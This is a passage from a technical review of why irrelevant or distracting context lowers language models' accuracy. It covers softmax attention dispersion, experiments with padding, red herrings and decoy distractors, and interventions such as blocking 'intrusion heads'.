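With a lead of 5 points, e^d is about 148. The relevant token gets 60% of the weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Rearranging the formula gives the lead that the token needs to keep a given weight:

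d = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w))

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed to keep a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

Every tenfold increase in irrelevant text raises the required lead by 2.3 points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this a steep requirement and doubts that ordinary training meets it when the relevant facts are sparse. The last column could also be read as showing that the requirement is modest, since the lead grows less than threefold when the irrelevant text grows ten-thousandfold.

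Measured attention weights shrink roughly as the formula predicts. *LaPA²* (2025) finds that as a model generates more text, the attention a fixed opening passage receives falls approximately in inverse proportion to the total length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) fits nearly the same formula to the weight on a target token a few places back. Length accounts for 91% to 94% of the variation in the reciprocal of that weight.

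But in real text, some irrelevant tokens score higher than others. It takes 22,000 tokens scoring 10 points below the relevant one to match its weight, but only one irrelevant token with the same score. Hayase and Karakida (2026) build a general theory on this in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. Earlier papers gave different rates at which a model must sharpen its scores as the context length n grows, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida show that the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. So the length of the irrelevant text matters less than how much of it the head scores as relevant, which gives some support to the rival view that misleading content is what degrades judgment.

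### The proof that attention must spread out

Veličković and colleagues proved that softmax attention cannot stay focused in an arbitrarily long context. They call the spreading "dispersion".

The proof first assumes that all the scores lie within a fixed range of width δ. Even if one token has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest, its weight is at most e^δ / *n*. (More generally, the exponent is δ/θ, where θ is the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before step 2.) As *n* grows, this upper bound falls to zero for every token.

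The second part shows that the scores in a standard model have fixed limits. The vocabulary is finite, so only finitely many vectors can enter the first layer. The layers that process tokens one at a time are continuous functions, which turn a limited range of inputs into a limited range of outputs. Attention only takes averages, and an average can't fall outside the range of the values averaged. The limits therefore hold at every layer, however long the context is.

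The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, softmax weights over the whole context, and a temperature above zero that doesn't fall as the context grows. It therefore doesn't apply to a head that reads only the last few hundred tokens or a model that multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the context length.

To demonstrate dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to name the category of the largest item in a set. There were ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the training sets contained 5 to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. These results exaggerate the harm from neutral material, because the sizes were random numbers between 0 and 1, and a larger set therefore also contains items closer in size to the largest. On average, the largest item exceeds the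 second largest by about 0.06 in a set of 16 and by 0.00006 in a set of 16,384.

How much dispersion matters in practice depends on δ, the distance between the highest and lowest score in a head. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of computer code and found that δ averaged 5.69. At that value, a head can give one token among 4,000 at most 7% of its weight. The largest δ in any head was 14.78, which would allow one token more than 99% of the weight among 4,000 and 72% among a million. Dispersion therefore seriously limits the average head but hardly limits the sharpest ones. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a related limit for another kind of attention and notes that it becomes informative only in contexts far longer than e^(2B), where B is the largest possible size of a score.

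### From 500 documents to 10,000

The most direct evidence that dispersion causes errors comes from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a question and a collection of documents, then output the code number of the document with the answer. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. In a late layer, where the model has effectively chosen the first digit of its answer, they measured how much of the attention output came from the right document.

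| Documents | Share of the layer's output from the right document | Right document named |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

These questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately included documents that resemble the right one, and the larger collections contain more of them, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion. A conventional search model scores each document separately, so no document can take weight from another, yet its success rate also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of the decline on MS MARCO could therefore come from these similar documents.

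HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, gives a cleaner comparison. On these questions, the conventional model fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, while BlockSearch fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. When Gollapudi and colleagues modified BlockSearch to multiply its scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, as the formula for *d* suggests, it reached 56.8% with 10,000 documents. Another version, which shortlisted 256 documents partway through and let the later layers attend only to those, reached 78.5%, close to the conventional model.

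Sharpening attention again restored much of the performance, which is good evidence that dispersion was a cause. Gollapudi and colleagues found the same pattern in a second small model, but both models had to handle far more documents than they had in training. Google's Gemini-3-flash, with no special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the MS MARCO test. That is close to the conventional model's result, so dispersion may have contributed little to the drop.

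### Does length do harm by itself?

If irrelevant text does harm by taking weight from the relevant evidence, then even meaningless filler should do some harm. Two early studies made this plausible. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) placed the document containing the answer at different positions among irrelevant ones. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models did worst when it was in the middle. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) padded the same reasoning questions to different lengths with different kinds of text. Accuracy fell with every kind of padding, though by different amounts, and it fell long before the input reached the models' official limits.

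Du and colleagues designed a stricter test. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens in between. To check that the model could still find the facts, they had it recite the problem word for word in a separate run. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at the full length, as many as without the padding. Its accuracy on those problems nevertheless fell by 24.2 percentage points. (Recitation held up less well elsewhere. Mistral 7B's success on the same problems fell by 28.9 points at full length.)

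They then replaced the essays they had used as padding with blank spaces, moved the spaces in front of the facts so that the facts stayed next to the question, and finally masked the padding, which sets its attention weight to zero. The table gives the percentage points lost with 30,000 added tokens.

| Model and task | Essays | Spaces between facts and question | Spaces before the facts | Masked padding between facts and question |
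|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three numbers from a list | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral, adding three numbers from a list | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |

The last column counts against the averaging view. Masked tokens take no weight from other tokens, yet the models still lost between 12 and 50 points. Masking doesn't change the distance between the facts and the question, and Du and colleagues suggest that the models handle long distances badly because of the positions they were trained on. The human averaging formula has no counterpart to this effect of distance.

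The column for spaces before the facts gives this view more support. Llama and Mistral register position through the distance between tokens, and here the facts stay close to the question, so the spaces most likely do harm by receiving attention, as the averaging view predicts. Du and colleagues therefore appear to have found two effects, though their title names only one. Added distance and competition for attention weight can each hurt performance without the other. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the columns mean little.

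The larger commercial models of the time were less affected. With spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers correctly at every length, and Gemini's score in school mathematics rose. A Claude model's score on multiple choice fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. This is below the 25% or so that guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

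Du and colleagues also had a model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the copy. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works whichever of the two effects causes the errors, but the model has to be able to find the facts first.

### Long contexts in late 2026

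These experiments used models that are now old or very small. OpenAI's MRCR test is a better guide to current models. Its hardest common version hides eight near-identical items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Six months later, the release page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that it scored 96.3% in that range, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting problem with long contexts.

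That seems a fair reading for finding a particular passage. It doesn't contradict the proof about dispersion, which concerns contexts of unlimited length, but it does mean that the problem isn't visible at a million tokens in the best model on this test. This is unsurprising given the formula. A token needs a lead of 16 points to hold 90% of a head's weight against a million equal competitors, and Veličković and colleagues had already measured a gap of 32.74 between the highest and lowest scores in one head of Gemma 7B.

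Tasks that require more than finding a passage still get harder for models as the input gets longer. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between points and asks, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a site that summarizes model releases, cites Anthropic's system card as showing that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. When the task was only to find the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Much of a longer list may be relevant to tracing a route, so the losses cannot be attributed to irrelevant text alone.

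Irrelevant text did some harm to slightly earlier models. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, performed 9% to 15% worse on olympiad mathematics when given long irrelevant inputs, and also wrote shorter reasoning. Mathematical reasoning is closer to judgment than retrieval is, so a near-perfect score on the MRCR retrieval test shouldn't be taken to settle how GPT-6 Astra weighs evidence.

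### Many heads, and somewhere to park the weight

One objection to the averaging view is that the formula describes a single head, while even BlockSearch has 448 heads across 28 layers. Some heads attend to many tokens and others focus on a few. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads differ too much for a single sharpening factor to suit them all as the context grows. Each layer also adds its output to a running record, so information one layer misses remains available to the next.

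Veličković and colleagues answer that the record preserves the information but does not combine it with anything. If the attention of every head that could read a fact has dispersed, the fact stays in the record but is not used. They concede that later layers can become sharp again, so nobody can predict from one layer's dispersion when the whole model will fail.

In BlockSearch, with 5,000 documents, at least one head in the late layer gave the right document the highest score for 33% of the questions, but the heads' combined scores ranked it first for only 6%. The model named the right document 18.8% of the time. Having many heads evidently preserved some information that the combined ranking lost, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

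Another objection is that an attention head may be able to keep irrelevant text out of its output by putting its weight elsewhere. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and in that case it usually puts much of the weight on the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning. Engineers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

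The neutral first impression in the human formula corresponds to the sink. Suppose the first impression has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 20, and a cue has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 3. The judgment is 0.552, and adding a neutral item with a weight of 1 lowers it only to 0.550. If the first impression has a weight of 1 instead, the same item lowers the judgment from 0.80 to 0.74. A heavily weighted neutral first impression keeps the judgment close to neutral from the start, so further neutral items barely change it. Two systems can therefore follow the same averaging rule while only one shows noticeable dilution.

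However, sinks don't solve the problem for a head that has a relevant token to find, because a sink adds to the total in step 3 and so can only lower that token's weight. When Gollapudi and colleagues gave BlockSearch an artificial sink, its success on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

Some newer designs depart from the formula. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets an attention head output almost nothing, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 on a long-context test with the gate and 31.7 without it. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses such gates and keeps attention over the full context in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a fixed-size running summary in which old material fades at a learned rate. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*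 (2025) analyzes a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so a fixed number of high-scoring tokens keep their weight at any context length.

If dilution in models came from softmax, it should be weaker in these designs, so they would be useful test cases. The evidence so far concerns where attention goes and whether models find information. Rizwan and colleagues' experiments used models of about a million parameters, which is far too small to settle the question, and the gate did not reproduce its published effect in them. The size of the sink and the preference for some positions also changed independently, so removing a sink may not make a model read its context more evenly.

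### From a smaller share to a weaker judgment

The hardest objection to answer is that attention averages vectors, whereas the human formula averages answers. In the human formula, an irrelevant item has a value of 0.5, which pulls the judgment toward the middle, but a token's value vector has no such scale. Suppose the two white beads' share of a head's output falls from 60% to 1.5%. The model's answer may slide gradually toward 0.5, but it doesn't have to. It can stay at 0.845 if later layers respond only to whether the beads' trace points to box A or box B, and it can lose the evidence entirely if those layers don't respond to traces below a certain strength.

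By the definitions used for judgments, BlockSearch's errors are closer to distraction than to dilution, which would move answers toward neutral. As the right document's share of the late layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, the size of the output shrank by only 36%, because material from other documents took its place. The task leaves little room for any other kind of error, since the model has to name a document and has no neutral answer available.

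The best reply for defenders of a shared mechanism comes from another of Veličković and colleagues' results. It compares a context that has one informative token among many copies of an uninformative one with a context that has only the uninformative copies. In a simple model with one attention head, the outputs for the two contexts converge as the copies multiply, because the informative token's weight falls to zero and the later steps are continuous. With enough filler, the model must therefore give the same answer it would have given without the evidence. If that answer is 0.5, the result is dilution.

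A model's answer without evidence may not be 0.5, though. If it leans toward box A and would answer 0.6, its answers after two white beads and after two red beads would both converge on 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. The argument also covers only where the answer ends up, and the answer could rise and fall before then.

Dispersion also differs from human dilution in scale. People's judgments shift after a single useless clue or a few details about someone's hobbies. Suppose a prompt has 300 irrelevant tokens and one relevant token with a lead of 5 points. Adding an irrelevant sentence of 30 tokens lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 2,500 more tokens. Dispersion might therefore explain why a model gives evidence too little weight in a very long file, but it's a poor explanation for a large shift after one sentence, unless that sentence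 scores nearly as high as the evidence.

A model could still have learned from the human writing in its training data to dilute evidence, as it learns other habits of human judgment. One useless remark would then shift its judgment as it shifts a person's. The size of the shift would depend on what the remark was about, and doubling the remark's length would change it little.

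## The view that models are misled by irrelevant content

If one irrelevant remark can shift a model's judgment, and a longer remark shifts it little more, the cause is probably the remark's content, not its length. Many researchers conclude that models use irrelevant material in their answers instead of merely giving the evidence less weight. If so, a few added words should be enough to do harm, text that resembles the question should do more harm than unrelated text, and wrong answers should contain traces of the added text. These traces are the most telling sign, because text that resembles the question could also do harm just by drawing attention away from the evidence.

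### Spare numbers in arithmetic problems

In 2023 Shi, Chen and colleagues published GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues followed in 2024 with GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

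*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply on GSM-IC and by as much as 65% on GSM-NoOp. The answer 185 is a clear case of distraction, because giving the useful numbers too little weight would not explain an error of exactly five.

Kukreja and colleagues ran GSM-IC on somewhat later models. In the table, "answer only" means they scored the first token of the answer, with no written working.

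| Model | Original problem | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, answer only | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answer only | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, answer only | 57.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B, answer only | 45.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B, with written steps | 66% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with written steps | 64% | 47% |

Two models of about the same size lost 6 and 17 points, so size alone doesn't determine how much the irrelevant sentence hurts performance. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and testing newer ones requires harder problems.

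### An economics exam with red herrings

Akimitsu wrote such a test, with 60 graduate microeconomics problems that each have a single correct answer and a worked solution. A typical problem is 226 words long. Akimitsu then made a second version of each problem by adding a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the way to reach it. The test gave every version to 38 models, five times with a request for an explanation and five times without. The models produced 45,600 answers, of which 45,402 could be scored.

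The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 18 points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, well within chance. More accurate models were no less affected on average, and losses among the strongest ranged from 2 to 23 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as the other models.

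Another model, Grok 4.3, marked the answers. Its marking probably doesn't explain the result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same marks on 97.6% of a sample. The loss was also larger, at 21 points, on the answers that a fixed rule could mark.

For the versions that asked for an explanation, the marking covered the reasoning too.

| Share of responses | Original problem | With a red herring |
|---|---|---|
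| Final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The models mostly reasoned their way to a wrong answer and evidently didn't give up or start guessing. A reader who checked only whether the argument was coherent would have missed the error.

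Akimitsu chose microeconomics because its problems often depend on an early either-or judgment. Suppose a problem asks how many hours a person will work, and the wage is so low that the answer is zero. A remark about how long the neighbors work might lead a model to assume that the person does work. Every later calculation could then be correct but apply to the wrong case. A slight influence at the start is enough to cause this error, which could explain why 37 words hurt performance so much even though so short a passage would disperse attention only slightly.

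This is strong evidence that irrelevant text still harms fairly recent models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but weaker evidence about how it does so. Akimitsu counted wrong answers without reporting what they were, so we don't know whether they contained material from the red herrings. Akimitsu also didn't test a version with 37 words of plainly unrelated filler, which would have separated the effect of the content from the effect of adding any text. To keep anyone from training a model on the problems, Akimitsu shares them only on request, so most readers have to trust that the passages are irrelevant.

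With a red herring, the five models without a reasoning mode became slightly more likely to repeat the same answer across the five attempts, while models that reason by default became slightly less likely to. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode settle on one wrong answer, which would make sense if a particular passage suggested a particular mistake. But the measure counts repeated answers whether they are right or wrong, and the changes were under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

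In separate runs, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated problems with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, although they got more of them wrong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.071), so it may not be real. The ratings still suggest that the models didn't recognize the red herring as an obstacle, since otherwise they should have rated those problems harder. The title's "more confident" goes too far, because rating a problem as easy is different from being sure of one's answer. A longer description may simply make a problem look more fully specified.

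The red herrings also reduced accuracy more on problems that models had rated easier. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the easiest-rated quarter of problems and by 6.1 points on the hardest-rated quarter. Part of this gap arises because accuracy can't fall on problems that a model never solves. Even without a red herring, models never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated. When Akimitsu excluded the problems that a model had never solved, the trend became weaker and less certain.

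### Random text and near matches

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of distractors matters by adding three kinds to 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. The tests cover answering from documents, reasoning, tool use, and social bias and other undesirable tendencies. The distractors were documents on random subjects, random conversations between other users and a chatbot, and "hard negatives", which are texts that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. The table gives each model's average score.

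| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

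Hard negatives did the most harm to every model. However, the reported averages exaggerate the losses because they are harmonic means, in which one very low score can outweigh ten good ones. The last model's average fell by 80%, largely because its score for handling retail customers with tools fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the arithmetic mean by 29%.

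Some of the hard negatives were also probably relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them, and the team removed any that changed the correct answer or gave it away. But the team describes the ones for the science questions as "conflicting", and a text that contradicts the facts is bad evidence rather than irrelevant content, like the sentence that calls Munich the capital of Germany. The random documents and conversations don't have this problem, and they still lowered every model's score. But they also made the input longer, which may explain part of the drop.

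Scores on a test of social bias also fell steeply with hard negatives in the context, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Yet Lee and colleagues cite their hard-negative scores as proof that random text can undo a model's safety training.

Next they sorted all the distractors into five groups by how closely they resembled the question, using a program that compares the meaning of texts. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning. The extra reasoning seems to have gone to text that looked relevant. But the closest group presumably contained mostly hard negatives and the most distant group mostly random text, so this result largely repeats the table.

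In Akimitsu's exam, by contrast, the red herrings didn't lengthen the models' reasoning. A model may treat a passage written into the problem as part of it, but check whether a separate document is relevant.

Lee and colleagues also examined attention directly, using a small Qwen3 model and very simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, you have a cat and a dog, and the added text gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148. When the model answered incorrectly, far more of its strongest attention had gone to the added text than when it answered correctly. This result is equally consistent with the model using the text and with the text drawing attention away from the question.

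Lee and colleagues let the models work as agents that could search and calculate, which improved their scores on clean questions. With any kind of distractor, however, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent treats its context as reliable, searches for similar material, and carries early mistakes into later steps. If distractors only reduced the weight given to relevant evidence, it is not obvious that one misreading would lead an agent to produce more irrelevant material.

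### Rewarding the use of relevant text

If models go wrong by using the wrong text, training them to pick the right text should help. Lee and colleagues built a training set of questions with distractors and tried three methods on it. The first showed the model good answers to imitate. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward here was for a correct final answer. The third method added a "rationale-aware reward" for reasoning that copied or paraphrased the useful passage between two markers. A judge model compared the marked text with the correct passage.

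| Average score with hard negatives | Before training | Imitation | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The passage reward added about two points for each model. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers amid distractors. The largest model improved much less, and most of its gain came from the passage reward. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor also fell during training, as the view predicts.

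However, the result doesn't rule out length as the cause. Copying out the relevant facts also helped in Du and colleagues' experiments, where the padding was neutral and the harm came from length. Restating the evidence next to the answer helps a model whether the rest of the context is misleading or merely long.

### Decoys that compete for the answer

The averaging view has a formula, and Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, supply one for the rival view. In dispersion, many weak tokens together take weight from the evidence. In their account, one strong rival is enough. Suppose the evidence loses whenever any distractor's attention score passes a certain limit, and that a single distractor does so with probability 0.00135. (This is the chance that a normally distributed score exceeds its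 average by three standard deviations.) The probability that none of *N* distractors passes the limit is then:

0.99865^N

The chance that the evidence outscores every distractor is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. To stay ahead, the evidence needs a lead that grows roughly with the square root of 2 ln *N*, where *N* is the number of distractors. The derivation assumes that distractors' scores are independent and normally distributed. Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in two small models and found that this assumption doesn't strictly hold, although the highest scores were mostly close to the predicted size.

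The *N* in the formula counts only distractors that can compete with the evidence. To find these, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence stating a secret code among other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for the code. The model was always right with up to 400 unrelated sentences, and also when the other sentences gave numbers in the same format under a different label, such as "backup code". Its accuracy fell almost to zero when the other sentences were identical to the true one except for the number.

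Ghaffari and colleagues then kept the number of distractors at 50 and varied how many of them were identical decoys of this kind. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of picking at random among the matching sentences.

| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Accuracy | Random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
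| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Each figure comes from only 15 trials. The 0.67 is 10 correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 85%, but the steep fall is still clear.

This result is harder to interpret because the accuracy is about what guessing would produce. If two sentences state different codes in the same words, no reader can tell which is true. Such a decoy is conflicting evidence, so the experiment measures what happens when a question has no determinable answer. The "backup code" result, in which the model made no mistakes, is more informative about irrelevant text.

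Two other experiments by the same team avoid this difficulty. In one, GPT-4o had to find a fact in a long passage from a novel. The passage also contained several similar statements, and only the story made clear which one the question meant. GPT-4o was right in all 10 trials with 100 sentences, and in 8 of 10 at each length of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were values from the similar statements, as the view predicts, but the sample is very small.

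The other experiment kept the length fixed at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. One question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other 299 records concerned unrelated objects or other facts from the same fictional world. When every record named some character's castle in the same wording, Claude was right in 32 of 36 cases and GPT-4.1 in 58 of 60. Claude's figure is uncertain because more than a third of the calls to it failed for technical reasons. Records about characters with the same surname, such as Robert Baratheon, caused almost no errors. With length held constant, only competing content reduced accuracy, and the reduction was small.

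### From "Computers are useful" to a weaker "Berlin"

Kukreja and colleagues studied how an irrelevant sentence affects models internally. They gave a model the text "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability. Then they put various sentences before the text and measured the logit again.

| Added sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
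|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third, measured against any word whose own score stays the same. The longer sentence about computers cuts them to a tenth, which is nearly as bad as the false statement about Munich. Kukreja and colleagues traced the process through the model:

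1. Early on, the model adds associated information to each word. It does this for "Germany" and for "Computers" alike. The sentence about computers leaves the information attached to "Germany" practically unchanged, so "Berlin" doesn't lose support because the model has lost track of the country.
2. Some attention heads copy words from the added sentence to the last position in the text, where the model chooses the next word. Kukreja and colleagues checked this by replacing the content at one word while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' output moved toward the replacement. They call this copying "parroting".
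3. Heads in the middle layers look for the kind of thing the question asks for, in this case a city. They handle irrelevant text well, giving it about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a stated answer. But the copied words have reached the last position by another route.
4. A small number of heads, mostly in the later layers, turn part of their attention to the added sentence. They then promote words to do with computers and contribute less to "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads.

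To test whether the word "Computers" directly lowers support for "Berlin", Kukreja and colleagues split each intrusion head's output into the part that came from the added sentence and the part that came from everything else. The part from the added sentence promoted computer words but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the contributions from the question itself had become weaker.

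This finding partly supports both views. The model does pick up the irrelevant content, as it must if that content misleads it. But when Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length, much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared, while the promotion of the wrong words remained. The weaker support therefore comes largely from adding text of any kind, which is closer to the averaging view.

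However, a simple loss of attention to the question doesn't explain the harm. In Llama and Mistral, the intrusion heads took nearly all the attention they gave the added sentence from the attention sink at the start of the text, and the question kept almost all of its share. The harm also stopped growing once the added text reached about 50 tokens, whereas dispersion would continue as more text was added.

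### Undoing the intrusion

Kukreja and colleagues tried several ways to reverse the damage from irrelevant text. Some use a clean run, in which the model processes the same question without that text.

| Intervention | What it recovers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the middle layers' attention heads their clean output at the last position | 41% to 90% of the right answer's lost logit in four of five models | Needs a clean run; removes 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context in those four models |
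| Stop the same heads from attending to the added text at the last position | Almost nothing | Needs to know where the added text is |
| Replace everything at the last position of one late layer with the clean version | 97.6% of lost accuracy on four tests | Needs a clean run for every token of the answer |
| Stop about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context at the last position | 56.9% of lost accuracy | Needs access to the model's internals; some loss when context is useful |
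| Do the same to 20 heads, including some that read useful context | 30.5% of lost accuracy | Blocks some useful reading |

A clean run requires someone to know already which text is irrelevant, and they could more simply delete that text. The 97.6% figure is useful for diagnosis because it shows that most of the damage is at the position where the model chooses its next word. But the replacement does more than undo the damage, since on GSM-IC it raised Llama-3.1-70B's score to 65.6%, well above the 57.8% the model scored on the original problems.

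Blocking ten heads, about 1% of the total, is more practical because it doesn't require a clean run. The heads Kukreja and colleagues chose using simple factual questions also worked on arithmetic and medical questions. The average recovery may be lower than 56.9%, because they give two figures for the medical test, 63% and 45%, and using 45% brings the average to about 52%.

The harm from blocking the heads depends on what is in the context. When all of it was helpful, blocking them hardly affected the answers. When the context mixed useful and irrelevant text, blocking attention to all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. In one medical comparison, adding an abstract that was supposed to be irrelevant had raised the accuracy of Pythia, another of the models, from 62% to 66%, and blocking the heads lowered it to 57%. The heads don't distinguish relevant from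 irrelevant text, so the intervention works best when someone can identify the irrelevant text.

All of this analysis of the models' inner workings comes from five small models, released between 2019 (GPT-2 XL) and 2024. None had received the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the pattern, since a short irrelevant sentence raised the right answer's logit by 0.5 on average. It is unknown whether anything like intrusion heads causes GPT-5.5's errors on Akimitsu's problems.

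### People who take a detail for a clue

People can also use irrelevant details. Igou and Bless attribute dilution to people's assumption that speakers mention things for a reason, and a pupil who reads about five small kiwis could reasonably assume that they matter. Most numbers in schoolbook problems are meant to be used. A model that has learned from many such problems may have come to expect this too, and the answer 185 would then come from a habit that is usually sensible but wrong here. Akimitsu's red herrings, which are designed to look relevant, could mislead models in the same way.

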